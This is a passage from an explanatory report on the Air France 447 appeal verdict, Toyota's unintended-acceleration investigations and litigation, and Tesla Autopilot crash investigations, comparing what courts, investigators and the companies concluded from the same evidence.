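Prosecutors appealed ten days later. After a second trial in late 2025, the appeal court found both companies guilty on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The sum is trivial for either company, so the verdict matters mostly for their reputations. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, a phrase that many news reports repeated.

The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), listed four faults by Airbus:

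- It did not add a cockpit message explaining the source of the failure, which the court thought it should have done as soon as the first incidents involving all three probes occurred.
- It had not introduced a specific stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It kept the loss of airspeed in the "major" category when it should have treated it as "hazardous". In the court's view this left EASA unable to order changes to procedures and training, and prevented the grounding of the aircraft.
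- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew. The court wrote of its "silences" and delays, which had put off decisions about training.

Air France's two faults were inadequate training, and a failure to learn from its own crews' icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

Both courts therefore thought Airbus had known enough to do more. Newsday (2026) reports that an Associated Press investigation found Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. The 2023 ruling counted the failure to replace the probes among Airbus's faults, but the appeal court's list of faults does not include it. The appeal court mainly faulted Airbus for what it failed to tell pilots, airlines and EASA.

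The BEA had found that EASA reviewed the icing incidents itself and confirmed their existing severity rating of "major", which makes it harder to say that Airbus kept the agency from acting. However, the BEA also found that this rating rested on assumptions about pilots that proved wrong in this accident. Boeing had given an unwanted MCAS activation the same rating, based on similar assumptions.

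### Why the same evidence gave different results

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, 2012 | What happened, and what could prevent it happening again? | A chain of events, with explanations in training, displays and industry feedback |
| Investigating judges, 2019 | Is there enough evidence for a trial? | No |
| Trial court, 2023 | Were the companies negligent, and did that certainly contribute to the deaths? | Negligent, but the link was only probable |
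| Appeal court, 2026 | The same | Yes, indirectly but certainly |

The BEA's answer is compatible with either verdict. A safety investigator can call a missing message a contributing factor because adding one might help a future crew, without deciding whether it would have saved Flight 447. A criminal court can convict only if it finds a definite link between a particular company's fault and the deaths.

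The two criminal courts' rulings are harder to reconcile because both courts considered the same charge. They seem to differ because the courts treated the pilots differently. The presiding appeal judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", The Standard reported. The appeal court found that each fault had contributed to "creating the situation" that allowed the deaths. Read literally, this requires certainty that the fault helped to put the crew in that situation, but not that they would have survived without it.

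That distinction matters because it is hard to prove that correcting any one of the faults would have saved the people on board. One copilot said within 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds, so the copilots already knew part of what an airspeed message would have shown, though it might still have pointed them to the right procedure. A stall recovery procedure helps only pilots who realise that they are stalling, and these pilots never did. The experts the appeal court relied on thought the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain returned, but the BEA was much more pessimistic about recovery at that point.

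The argument about information and training is stronger. Pilots who had practised this failure at high altitude, and knew that other crews had met it, would have been less surprised and more likely to hold the pitch steady. It is reasonable to say that the lack of information and training certainly contributed to the crash, even if nobody can be sure that providing them would have prevented it.

The pilots' inputs plainly contributed to the accident, so "solely and entirely responsible" overstates the evidence if it describes how the accident happened. The phrase makes more sense as a judgement about responsibility, with the court seeing the pilots' mistakes as a result of the position the companies had put them in. France's main pilots' union, the SNPL, was more moderate. According to Newsday, it welcomed the conviction and said it would be "unacceptable" to hold the pilots solely responsible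 when there had been systemic failures.

The conviction is not final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026. The court will decide whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and, according to Airways, will not reconsider the facts of the crash. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or send the case back for another trial.

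## Toyota's electronic throttle, 2009 to 2014: when investigators found no software fault and a jury did

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES350 crashed in San Diego, California, after its accelerator stuck and it sped at more than 100 miles an hour. The Saylor crash, as it became known, killed four members of one family. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, blamed a floor mat, and it was right about this crash. A dealer had put in an unsecured rubber mat made for a larger Lexus, and the mat had trapped the pedal at full throttle, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota later admitted was accurate.

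It was harder to explain why owners of many other Toyotas had reported that their cars sped up by themselves. Toyota blamed floor mats, and in early November 2009 it said there was "no evidence to support" theories about other causes. Its spokesman, Irv Miller, pointed out that the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, had closed six investigations in six years without finding an electronic fault. From January 2010, Toyota blamed sticking pedals as well.

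### How an electronic throttle works

In older cars a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, a valve that controls how much air enters the engine and so how much power it produces. Toyota began replacing the cable in the 2002 Camry, according to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). In the new system two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer works out how far to open the throttle, and an electric motor moves the valve.

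This software does much less than Autopilot, but a fault in it could still be dangerous because the computer might open the throttle when the driver isn't pressing the accelerator, or hold it open after the driver lets go. Toyota built in several defences. If one pedal sensor fails, for example, the computer limits the throttle to about 18 degrees. If either sensor shows that the driver has released the pedal, the computer cuts the fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions a minute.

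NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes. But power brakes use engine vacuum to multiply the driver's force on the pedal, and an engine produces little vacuum when the throttle is wide open. A driver who pumps the pedal can use up the vacuum and must then press much harder. NHTSA showed that a Camry travelling at up to 30 mph, with the throttle well open and no vacuum left, would still slow down if the driver pressed the brake with 112 pounds of force.

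### What NASA tested

NHTSA asked NASA for help in 2010. Its defects office had no software engineers during its Toyota investigations, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy that has been very critical of Toyota. NASA's team had access to Toyota's engineers, design documents and more than 280,000 lines of source code. It concentrated on the 2005 Camry and approached the problem in several ways:

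- It studied owners' complaints. NHTSA had received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration from 2000 to 2010, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas. The reports did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but they did rise after publicity.
- It examined six cars bought from owners who had complained, and exposed them to electromagnetic interference far above the levels used for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.
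- It took pedal assemblies apart. In a faulty one it found a tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal that had grown between two contacts and caused a partial short circuit. This made the car jumpy and could defeat one of the fail-safes, but the throttle still closed when the driver released the pedal. A large unwanted opening would have needed a second fault with exactly the right resistance and timing.
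- It searched the code with automated tools, built models of the throttle logic and checked whether the software could run out of time. It found no defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings owners had described. It found single faults that could open the throttle by less than 5 degrees, but the brakes could easily hold the car at those openings.

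### "Cannot occur"

The US government published the study in February 2011. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Transport Secretary Ray LaHood announced that there was "no electronic-based cause", a much more categorical statement than NASA's. Toyota's chief quality officer for North America, Steve St. Angelo, went further, saying that the system's design and testing ensured that "a real world, un-commanded acceleration of the vehicle cannot occur", WardsAuto reported.

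NASA warned that no reasonable amount of testing could prove software as complex as Toyota's free of errors, so the lack of proof that the electronic throttle had caused unintended acceleration "does not vindicate the system".

Some of the report's own figures show that a clean test record is very weak evidence against a rare software fault. Toyota told NASA that it had done 35 million miles of system-level testing from 2005 to 2010. Owners were reporting unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused every one of those reports, a fault that rare would have had only about a one in 40 chance of appearing in Toyota's tests. The real chance could be higher, because owners probably don't report every incident and test drivers may put more strain on a car than ordinary drivers do.

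NASA's other evidence better supports Toyota's case. Complaints didn't rise fairly consistently as the electronic throttle spread through Toyota's range, as they should have if software had caused most of the incidents. Data from event recorders, which store what a car was doing around a crash, also showed that the brakes hadn't been applied in some cars. In one of the 58 field inspections for which NHTSA published recorder data, a Camry had run into a building while parking, with no brake application recorded. Investigators of recent Tesla crashes have also had to ask which pedal the driver pressed. This evidence makes software an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern of complaints, but it can't rule out software as the cause of a particular crash.

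### Michael Barr's review of the code

Lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. Barr wrote in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that from January 2012 he led a team of seven engineers who reviewed Toyota's source code. They worked in a guarded room in Maryland and had much more time than NASA. They also had code that NASA had not seen, for a second chip that monitored the main processor.

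Barr presented the results in 2013 at the trial of *Bookout v. Toyota* in Oklahoma. His slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe how a single corrupted bit, the smallest unit of computer memory, could leave the throttle open.

The main processor ran 24 small programs called tasks. One, known at trial as Task X because its real name was confidential, read the pedal and updated the throttle command every eight milliseconds. Another task read this command and drove the throttle motor. The operating system kept a record in memory of which tasks should run, and if one bit in that record flipped, Task X could stop. The motor task would then keep using the last command, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

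Toyota had several layers of protection against such failures, but Barr thought each had a gap:

| Protection | Barr's objection |
|---|---|
| Duplicate copies of important data, which reveal corruption | Toyota kept none for the throttle command or the operating system's critical data |
| Fail-safe modes that limit or stop the engine | All five were in Task X, so they would fail along with it |
| A watchdog, which restarts the computer if software stops responding | It could not detect the death of most tasks |
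| The separate monitor chip | It relied on the driver to do something first, such as press or release the brake |

Engineers working for the plaintiffs tested real cars by killing one software task at a time. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the failure went undetected in at least one test. In a test of Task X with a set speed of 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph and accelerated for 30 seconds without any fail-safe activating.

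Barr also argued that NASA had relied on wrong information. In its report, NASA listed hardware that detects and corrects flipped bits as one of the system's protections, but Barr found that the 2005 Camry's main processor had no such hardware. According to Safety Research & Strategies, he testified that Toyota had told NASA in an email that the processor had it. If so, Toyota was citing NASA's study as independent support when part of the study rested on Toyota's own mistaken description.

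Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified for the plaintiffs, criticised how Toyota wrote its software. The code had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change, and Koopman thought five or ten would be acceptable. Barr counted 81,514 violations of the car industry's voluntary coding rules. These counts are good evidence of careless engineering, which makes bugs more likely, but they can't show that a bug ever opened a throttle on the road.

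Toyota did not deny that its software had bugs. One of its witnesses, identified in the slides as Mr Ishii, said in a deposition that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether they are important. According to Barr, Toyota's expert pointed to the system's "layers of protection" and described the monitor chip's brake check as a designed fail-safe, but did not rebut most of Barr's findings. This is an opponent's summary, so it may not be fair. Two months before the Oklahoma verdict, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that Toyota had asked the court in separate federal litigation to strike Barr's report.

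### What happened in Bookout's car?

The crash was in September 2007, almost two years before the Saylor crash. Jean Bookout, aged 76, could not stop her 2005 Camry as she left a highway. The car sped down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. The crash killed Bookout's passenger and friend, Barbara Schwarz, and seriously injured Bookout herself.

Toyota blamed driver error. Koopman (2014) points out that the floor mat and sticky pedal recalls did not cover this car. Toyota therefore could not easily rely on its usual mechanical explanations.

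Barr thought the death of Task X had "more likely than not" caused the crash. He reached this opinion largely by elimination. Photographs showed no sign that a mat had trapped the pedal, and inspections found no mechanical problem. Another expert thought the car would have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Schwarz had also described the driver as alert and using the brakes. But Barr acknowledged he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty.

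There was little physical evidence. The 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before a crash, so it could not show whether Bookout had pressed the accelerator or the brake. The software also kept no record of its own failures. Restarting the car would clear the fault, which Barr said "deletes" the evidence. He was right to criticise the design, but the lack of records also made it very hard to tell whether a fault had occurred.

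The best evidence for Bookout was a 150-foot skid mark from the right rear tyre and a shorter one from the left. Her lawyer, Graham Esdale, thought the verdict rested partly on these marks, because "Toyota just couldn't explain those away". They show that she was trying to stop. But Safety Research & Strategies attributes them to the parking brake, which a driver might also pull while pressing the accelerator by mistake, so they don't show which pedal her foot was on.

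The timing is also a problem for Barr's explanation. If Task X had died while Bookout was still pressing the accelerator, her next press of the brake should have triggered the monitor chip, which would have cut the engine's power. The tests showed that if the brake was already on, even lightly, when the task died, the chip could fail to act until the driver released the brake completely. But a driver normally releases the accelerator before braking, and a working Task X would have closed the throttle within milliseconds of that release. So for Barr's explanation to hold, there was probably another failure, or Bookout was pressing both pedals.

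Barr had some answers to this. He thought that a single memory error could both kill the task and change the throttle command, that the monitor chip's check was not fully reliable, and that other tasks could die at the same time. He demonstrated that the design could fail dangerously, but the evidence did not show that any of these failures happened in Bookout's car on that exit ramp.

In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The jurors only had to decide what was more likely than not, and could reasonably give weight to the skid marks and Toyota's poor engineering. Their verdict conflicts with NASA's report less than it seems to, because NASA had looked for a fault that could explain many complaints, and the jury was judging one crash.

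### What Toyota admitted in 2014

In March 2014 federal prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud and agreed to defer the case for three years. Toyota paid $1.2 billion, which Attorney General Eric Holder called the largest penalty of its kind ever imposed on a car company (Tucker, *US files charge against Toyota, $1.2B penalty*, Associated Press, 2014). In the agreement, Toyota admitted that it had misled American consumers about two mechanical causes of unintended acceleration.

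Toyota had known about the risk from floor mats for years. In 2007 NHTSA investigated the ES350, the model in the Saylor crash, and Toyota negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats instead of a recall of the cars. An internal email celebrated avoiding "upwards of $100 million + in unnecessary costs". After the Saylor crash, Toyota's public statements continued to leave out what its engineers knew:

| Date | What Toyota said | What it knew |
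|---|---|---|
| Early November 2009 | There was "no evidence to support" causes other than mats | Its engineers had reproduced a sticking pedal from an American car in September |
| 25 November 2009 | "We're very, very confident that we have addressed this issue" | The Corolla, which it had not recalled, was among the worst models in its own mat tests |
| 10 December 2009 | It had addressed "the root cause" | At about the same time it ordered changes to the pedals, labelled "minor" so that NHTSA would not notice |
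| January to February 2010 | It first learned of sticking pedals in the US in autumn 2009 | It had received American reports in August |

In October 2009 Toyota had also cancelled an earlier redesign of the pedals for American cars and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, to keep NHTSA from learning about the problem. After comparing a presentation to NHTSA with the original reports from Europe, one employee reportedly exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told."

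An internal Toyota presentation from September 2009 listed three confirmed types of unintended acceleration in North America, none of which involved software: trapped pedals, sticking pedals, and drivers pressing both pedals at once. Toyota's managers therefore seem to have believed the company's public statements about electronics, although they had few ways to detect a software fault that left no record.

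NASA's finding, Barr's analysis and Toyota's confession can therefore all be correct. NASA looked for a software fault behind the complaints and did not find one, while Barr showed that such a fault was possible. Toyota's claim to have addressed "the root cause" was misleading even if its software had never failed, because Toyota knew about sticking pedals and about cars it had not recalled. The confession does not make a software fault in Bookout's car any more likely, but it is a good reason to be cautious about assurances that only Toyota could check.

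Judge William Pauley accepted the agreement the next day, though he said Toyota's statements presented a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct", the Associated Press (2014) reported. Toyota (2014) responded that it had made "fundamental changes" since the recalls and that its repairs for the mats and pedals were effective.

The agreement also dealt directly with Toyota's public statements, which Boeing's 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX did not do in the same way. Toyota had to accept an independent monitor for three years. The monitor's duties included reviewing whether Toyota's procedures ensured that its statements to Americans about vehicle safety were "true and accurate". The monitor had no power to review whether Toyota's recall decisions were correct.

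## Tesla's Autopilot crashes in Florida, 2016, and California, 2018

The Camry in the Bookout case kept no record of what its driver or its software did before the crash. Teslas record both in detail, so Tesla can often say within days of a crash whether Autopilot was on and what the driver was doing. But outsiders usually need Tesla's help to read the data, and Tesla decides which parts to publish.

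One driver died while using Autopilot in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and another in Mountain View, California, in 2018. The NTSB agreed with Tesla that neither driver was paying attention, but it also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to both crashes. Tesla also defended Autopilot with a government safety statistic that turned out to be based on very poor data.

### Williston, May 2016

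On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A at 74 mph with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and travelled another 910 feet before stopping. The driver, who was 40, died.

Tesla published a blog post about the crash, *A Tragic Loss*, on 30 June, two days after NHTSA opened an investigation. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky.

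The lighting conditions were not especially difficult. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that the sun was high and behind the car, and that a witness who had been following the truck said glare wasn't a problem. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, while NHTSA (2017) put the time at seven seconds or more.

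Tesla's explanation implies that Autopilot would have braked on a duller day, which is very doubtful. The car's automatic emergency braking worked only if the camera and the radar both detected an obstacle. The camera's software recognised vehicles mainly from images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, so neither was well suited to detecting the side of a crossing trailer. Tesla may still have described the camera's image correctly, since a white trailer can be hard to distinguish from a pale sky.

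NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the dozen carmakers and several suppliers the agency asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. Tesla's system was therefore no worse than its competitors', but the weakness had little to do with the brightness of the sky. Before sunrise one day in March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died.

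### Hands off, on the wrong kind of road

Data from the Williston car showed that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. He apparently touched the wheel to stop each warning and then let go. The NTSB could not establish what he was doing instead.

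Autopilot allowed this because it measured the driver's attention by turning force on the steering wheel. The NTSB considered turning force a poor measure, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. At highway speeds, the software also gave its first warning only after one to five minutes.

The driver was also using Autopilot on a road it was not meant for. Tesla's manual said Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was for highways with entry and exit ramps. US-27A has ordinary junctions and private driveways, so traffic can cross it. But Tesla's software treated it as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the car go up to 90 mph. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, pointed out that the manual was ambiguous, because US-27A is "arguably a highway", and that very few owners read the manual anyway. He also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to believe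 they needn't pay attention.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop supervising for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and find a better way to check that drivers are paying attention.

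Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016. Autopilot now warned drivers sooner in some conditions, and Autosteer switched itself off if a driver needed too many warnings. But drivers could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings.

NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, but cautioned that closing the case did not rule one out. It agreed with the NTSB on most of the facts. NHTSA mainly examined whether the system had worked as designed, while the NTSB considered whether the design suited the people using it.

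The NTSB needed Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data, and warned that nobody could check such data without the manufacturer. The same problem came up after a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019.

### The 40% claim

NHTSA's closing report included a chart of how often Teslas crashed badly enough to set off their airbags. Electrek reported that the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles after Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA described this as a drop of almost 40%.

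Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, quoted the finding on Twitter the same day. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives. A footnote in NHTSA's report should have discouraged that reading, because it said the rates covered all miles driven after installation, whether or not drivers were using Autopilot.

Tesla cited the figure again after the Mountain View crash in March 2018. In April it said that NHTSA had found that even an early version of Autopilot "resulted in 40% fewer crashes". But in May, according to Insurance Journal, NHTSA told reporters that it had made only a "cursory comparison", which "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". It had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, because that might have called for further investigation.

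Tesla overstated the finding, but NHTSA was also at fault. The agency published a striking figure without the data behind it and took more than 15 months to correct Tesla's use of it.

By then Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company in Maryland, was suing to see the data. NHTSA had refused its February 2017 request because it thought releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released the data in November 2018, after a court ruled against NHTSA's position. The company published its results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

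### How missing miles can make a car look safer

Calculating crash rates before and after installation requires each car's odometer reading at installation. Tesla did not have this reading for most of the cars. It gave NHTSA the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, but for many cars one or both were missing. NHTSA left out miles it could not place in one period or the other but still counted the crashes.

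Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each travel 10,000 miles before they get the software and 10,000 miles after. They have ten crashes in total in each period, so the software makes no difference. Now suppose the records lack the mileage before installation for 400 of the cars.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Miles the cars really travelled | 10 million | 10 million |
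| True rate per million miles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Miles in the records | 6 million | 10 million |
| Calculated rate per million miles | 1.67 | 1.0 |

The crash rate seems to fall by 40%, although nothing has changed. In this example, the false improvement equals the share of the earlier miles that is missing.

The real data had the same weakness, as Quality Control Systems found when it sorted the cars by how complete their mileage was (the rates in brackets are crashes per million miles):

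| Cars | Mileage at installation | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,714 | Known exactly | 32 crashes in 42.0 million miles (0.76) | 64 in 52.8 million (1.21) |
| 8,881 | Somewhere between two readings | 36 in 22.7 million (1.59) | 45 in 63.2 million (0.71) |
| 14,260 | No earlier reading | 15 in zero miles | 46 in 78.4 million (0.59) |
| 14,791 | Neither reading; NHTSA assumed the cars had Autosteer from new | 3 in zero miles | 32 in 41.5 million (0.77) |
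| All 43,781, including 135 others | | 86 in 64.8 million (1.33) | 192 in 235.9 million (0.81) |

NHTSA had counted 18 pre-installation crashes in cars for which it counted no miles. In the group of 8,881 cars, it had ignored about another 59 million miles between the two readings.

A rough correction makes the improvement disappear. Leaving out those 18 crashes and assigning half of the 59 million miles to each period gives about 0.72 crashes per million miles both before and after Autosteer. The even split is a guess, and a different one could make Autosteer look better or worse, but the finding of an improvement depends too heavily on such guesses to be worth much.

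Among the only cars with complete mileage data, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed. These cars were just 13% of the total and may not have been typical, so the increase isn't good evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. In Quality Control Systems' statistical model, cars that had travelled further were less likely to have crashed, the opposite of what one would expect. The company took this as a possible sign that even these data were unreliable.

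The comparison itself also had problems. Some of the earlier miles were driven before the cars had automatic emergency braking, so that feature could explain part of any improvement. NHTSA had no data on similar Teslas without Autopilot, which would have been a natural comparison group.

In *A Tragic Loss*, Tesla had said the data was "unequivocal" in showing that Autopilot, with a driver supervising, was safer than manual driving. The independent evidence was mixed. A 2018 Highway Loss Data Institute study of insurance records, cited by Quality Control Systems, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

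### Mountain View, March 2018

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. At a junction on US Highway 101, the car moved left into the gore, the paved triangle between the main lanes and an exit lane. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and Huang died in hospital.

Tesla published its first blog post on 27 March, before it had recovered the car's data. It blamed the crash's severity on the barrier's crash cushion, a metal structure that should have absorbed much of the impact but had been crushed in an earlier crash. Tesla also said that Autopilot had no issues handling that section of highway, Electrek reported, and repeated the 40% claim. It promised to share no more details until the investigation was over, out of respect for the family's privacy.

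Three days later Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been on, and wrote that the car had given Huang "several visual and one audible hands-on warning" earlier in the trip. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the collision. Tesla added that he had about five seconds and 150 metres of "unobstructed view" of the barrier but did nothing.

On 10 April, after the family had hired lawyers, Tesla blamed Huang much more directly. It said he had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot, and had used it there anyway. Tesla said the day was clear, with several hundred feet of visibility, so "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was if he was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) quotes the statement, in which Tesla also denied moral and legal liability.

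### Did Tesla leave or did the NTSB remove it?

Tesla was a party to the investigation and had agreed not to release information about it without consulting the NTSB. On 1 April an NTSB spokesman said the agency was "unhappy" with what Tesla had published. Musk replied on Twitter the next day that Tesla "releases critical crash data affecting public safety immediately & always will". NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt spoke to Musk the following weekend and called the conversation "very constructive". Tesla published its statement blaming Huang a day or two later.

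Tesla and the NTSB disagree about what happened next. Tesla said the NTSB had threatened to remove it from the investigation if it made any more statements before the investigation ended, which could take one or two years. Tesla said it found this unacceptable, chose to withdraw on 10 April, and then corrected "misleading claims" about Autopilot.

The NTSB said Tesla had broken the agreement by releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Sumwalt told Musk by phone on 11 April, and by letter the next day, that the NTSB had decided to revoke Tesla's party status. Sumwalt objected to "uncoordinated releases of incomplete information".

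Tesla then accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety". It said the agency had itself been releasing incomplete information, and announced that it would complain to Congress. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reprints Tesla's full statement. The statement contains another doubtful statistic, that people in Teslas with Autopilot hardware were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. Tesla reached this figure by comparing its own cars, whether or not they were using Autopilot, with all vehicles on American roads, most of which were older and cheaper than a Tesla.

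Whether Tesla resigned or the NTSB expelled it makes little practical difference. Tesla had a reasonable complaint, because a year or more is a long time to stay silent if other drivers may be at risk. But its early releases did little to protect those drivers. It would have helped them most to know that Autopilot could steer towards a barrier at a junction like this one. Tesla's data included the steering angle, yet its statements focused on Huang's hands and the warnings he had received.

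### The last ten seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructed the end of the drive from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | The car follows another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, with the cruise speed set at 75 mph |
| 5.9 | About 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer turns left towards the gore. The car detects no hands on the wheel |
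| 3.9 | The car is fully inside the gore, 375 feet from the barrier. It no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to speed up from 62 mph |
| 0 | It hits the crash cushion at 70.8 mph. Huang has not braked or steered, and the car has given no collision warning |

The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The line on the left of the gore was clearer than the faded line on the right. Tesla's engineers suggested that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the clearer line. Once the car was in the gore, the software detected no obstacle ahead, because Tesla had not designed its collision warnings or emergency braking to recognise a crash cushion.

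Huang was probably playing a game on his phone. The game was the frontmost application when the car crashed, and the phone had been using about as much data as an online game needs. Phone records also showed the game active during his commute on each of the four previous days, although his wife said he never played while driving. The NTSB couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone. But it is hard to believe that he was watching the road, because he would have had to miss two traffic cones and a fallen barricade as well as the barrier.

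The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and Huang not responding because he was distracted and relied too heavily on Autopilot. It also found that Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" had contributed to the crash. When a Tesla was following another car on a highway, Autopilot let the driver keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes before the first warning. In Europe, a United Nations regulation required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its European cars complied.

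In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to monitor drivers more effectively. By early 2020 Tesla was the only one that had not formally replied, although it had again shortened the time before warnings.

### What held up

Tesla was right about the damaged crash cushion. The company called it "the reason the crash was so severe", according to Fully Loaded's *Vehicle drove into damaged 'crash cushion', according to preliminary US report*, and the NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working. A Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier, at more than 75 mph, and the Prius driver survived. The police failed to report the damage, and California's transport department was slow to replace the cushion.

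Several of Tesla's other statements were true but incomplete. As Tesla said, the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds, but the company told investigators that a light touch does not always register. Autopilot was steering the car towards the barrier during almost exactly those six seconds. Someone who read only Tesla's post could easily have thought that Huang had let the car drift.

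Huang received two visual warnings, which Tesla described as "several", and one of them led to the audible warning. All of the warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and they were prompts to put his hands on the wheel, not alerts to danger. In the last minute, the car did not detect his hands 43% of the time and gave no warning. Tesla initially wrote that the warnings came "earlier in the drive", but omitted this from its April statement.

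Tesla's claim that the crash could only have happened if Huang was inattentive is also fair but incomplete. An attentive driver would probably have steered back, as Huang had done before. But the crash also required Autopilot to steer out of its lane, which Tesla did not mention.

The claim that Autopilot had no issues on this stretch of road was wrong, at least for Huang's car. Four days before the crash, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's data showed Autosteer pulling left, apparently near the same gore, on that day and on 27 February. Both times Huang had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

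Tesla may not have known this in March, when it had not yet recovered the data. But by April it was citing Huang's complaints about that location as evidence that he should have been more careful. The complaints were good evidence of that, but also of a recurring Autopilot fault there.

The other claim investigators contradicted was the 40% figure. Tesla cited NHTSA for it, but the agency said it had not assessed whether the technology worked.

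### NHTSA's wider investigations

In its 2020 report, the NTSB also criticised NHTSA, calling the regulator's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because it relied on waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB said the regulator's defects office had failed to investigate thoroughly how drivers were misusing Autopilot.

In 2021 NHTSA opened a much broader investigation after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, to add more warnings and controls through a software update.

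NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It concluded that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were "insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision". The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion about the Williston crash seven years earlier. NHTSA said its analysis agreed with Tesla's conclusion in the recall documents, so Tesla had conceded more in a regulatory filing than in its statements about Huang. NHTSA also opened a review of whether the software update had fixed the problem.

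NHTSA has since investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can handle city streets as well as highways. In October 2024 it opened an investigation after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It wanted to know whether the software could recognise when sun glare, fog or dust was interfering with its cameras, and respond safely. In October 2025 it opened a second investigation, into reports that cars using the software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

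## The Key Largo crash, 2019: missing data and a jury verdict

On the evening of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the end of the road. The Tahoe struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed an inattentive driver, as it had after the Mountain View crash, and again the driver plainly was inattentive. But this time the victims were bystanders, and a jury judged Tesla's account and assigned the company a third of the fault. The jury also heard that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers it did not have the car's most detailed recording of the crash, although the recording was on Tesla's servers all along.

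### The end of Card Sound Road

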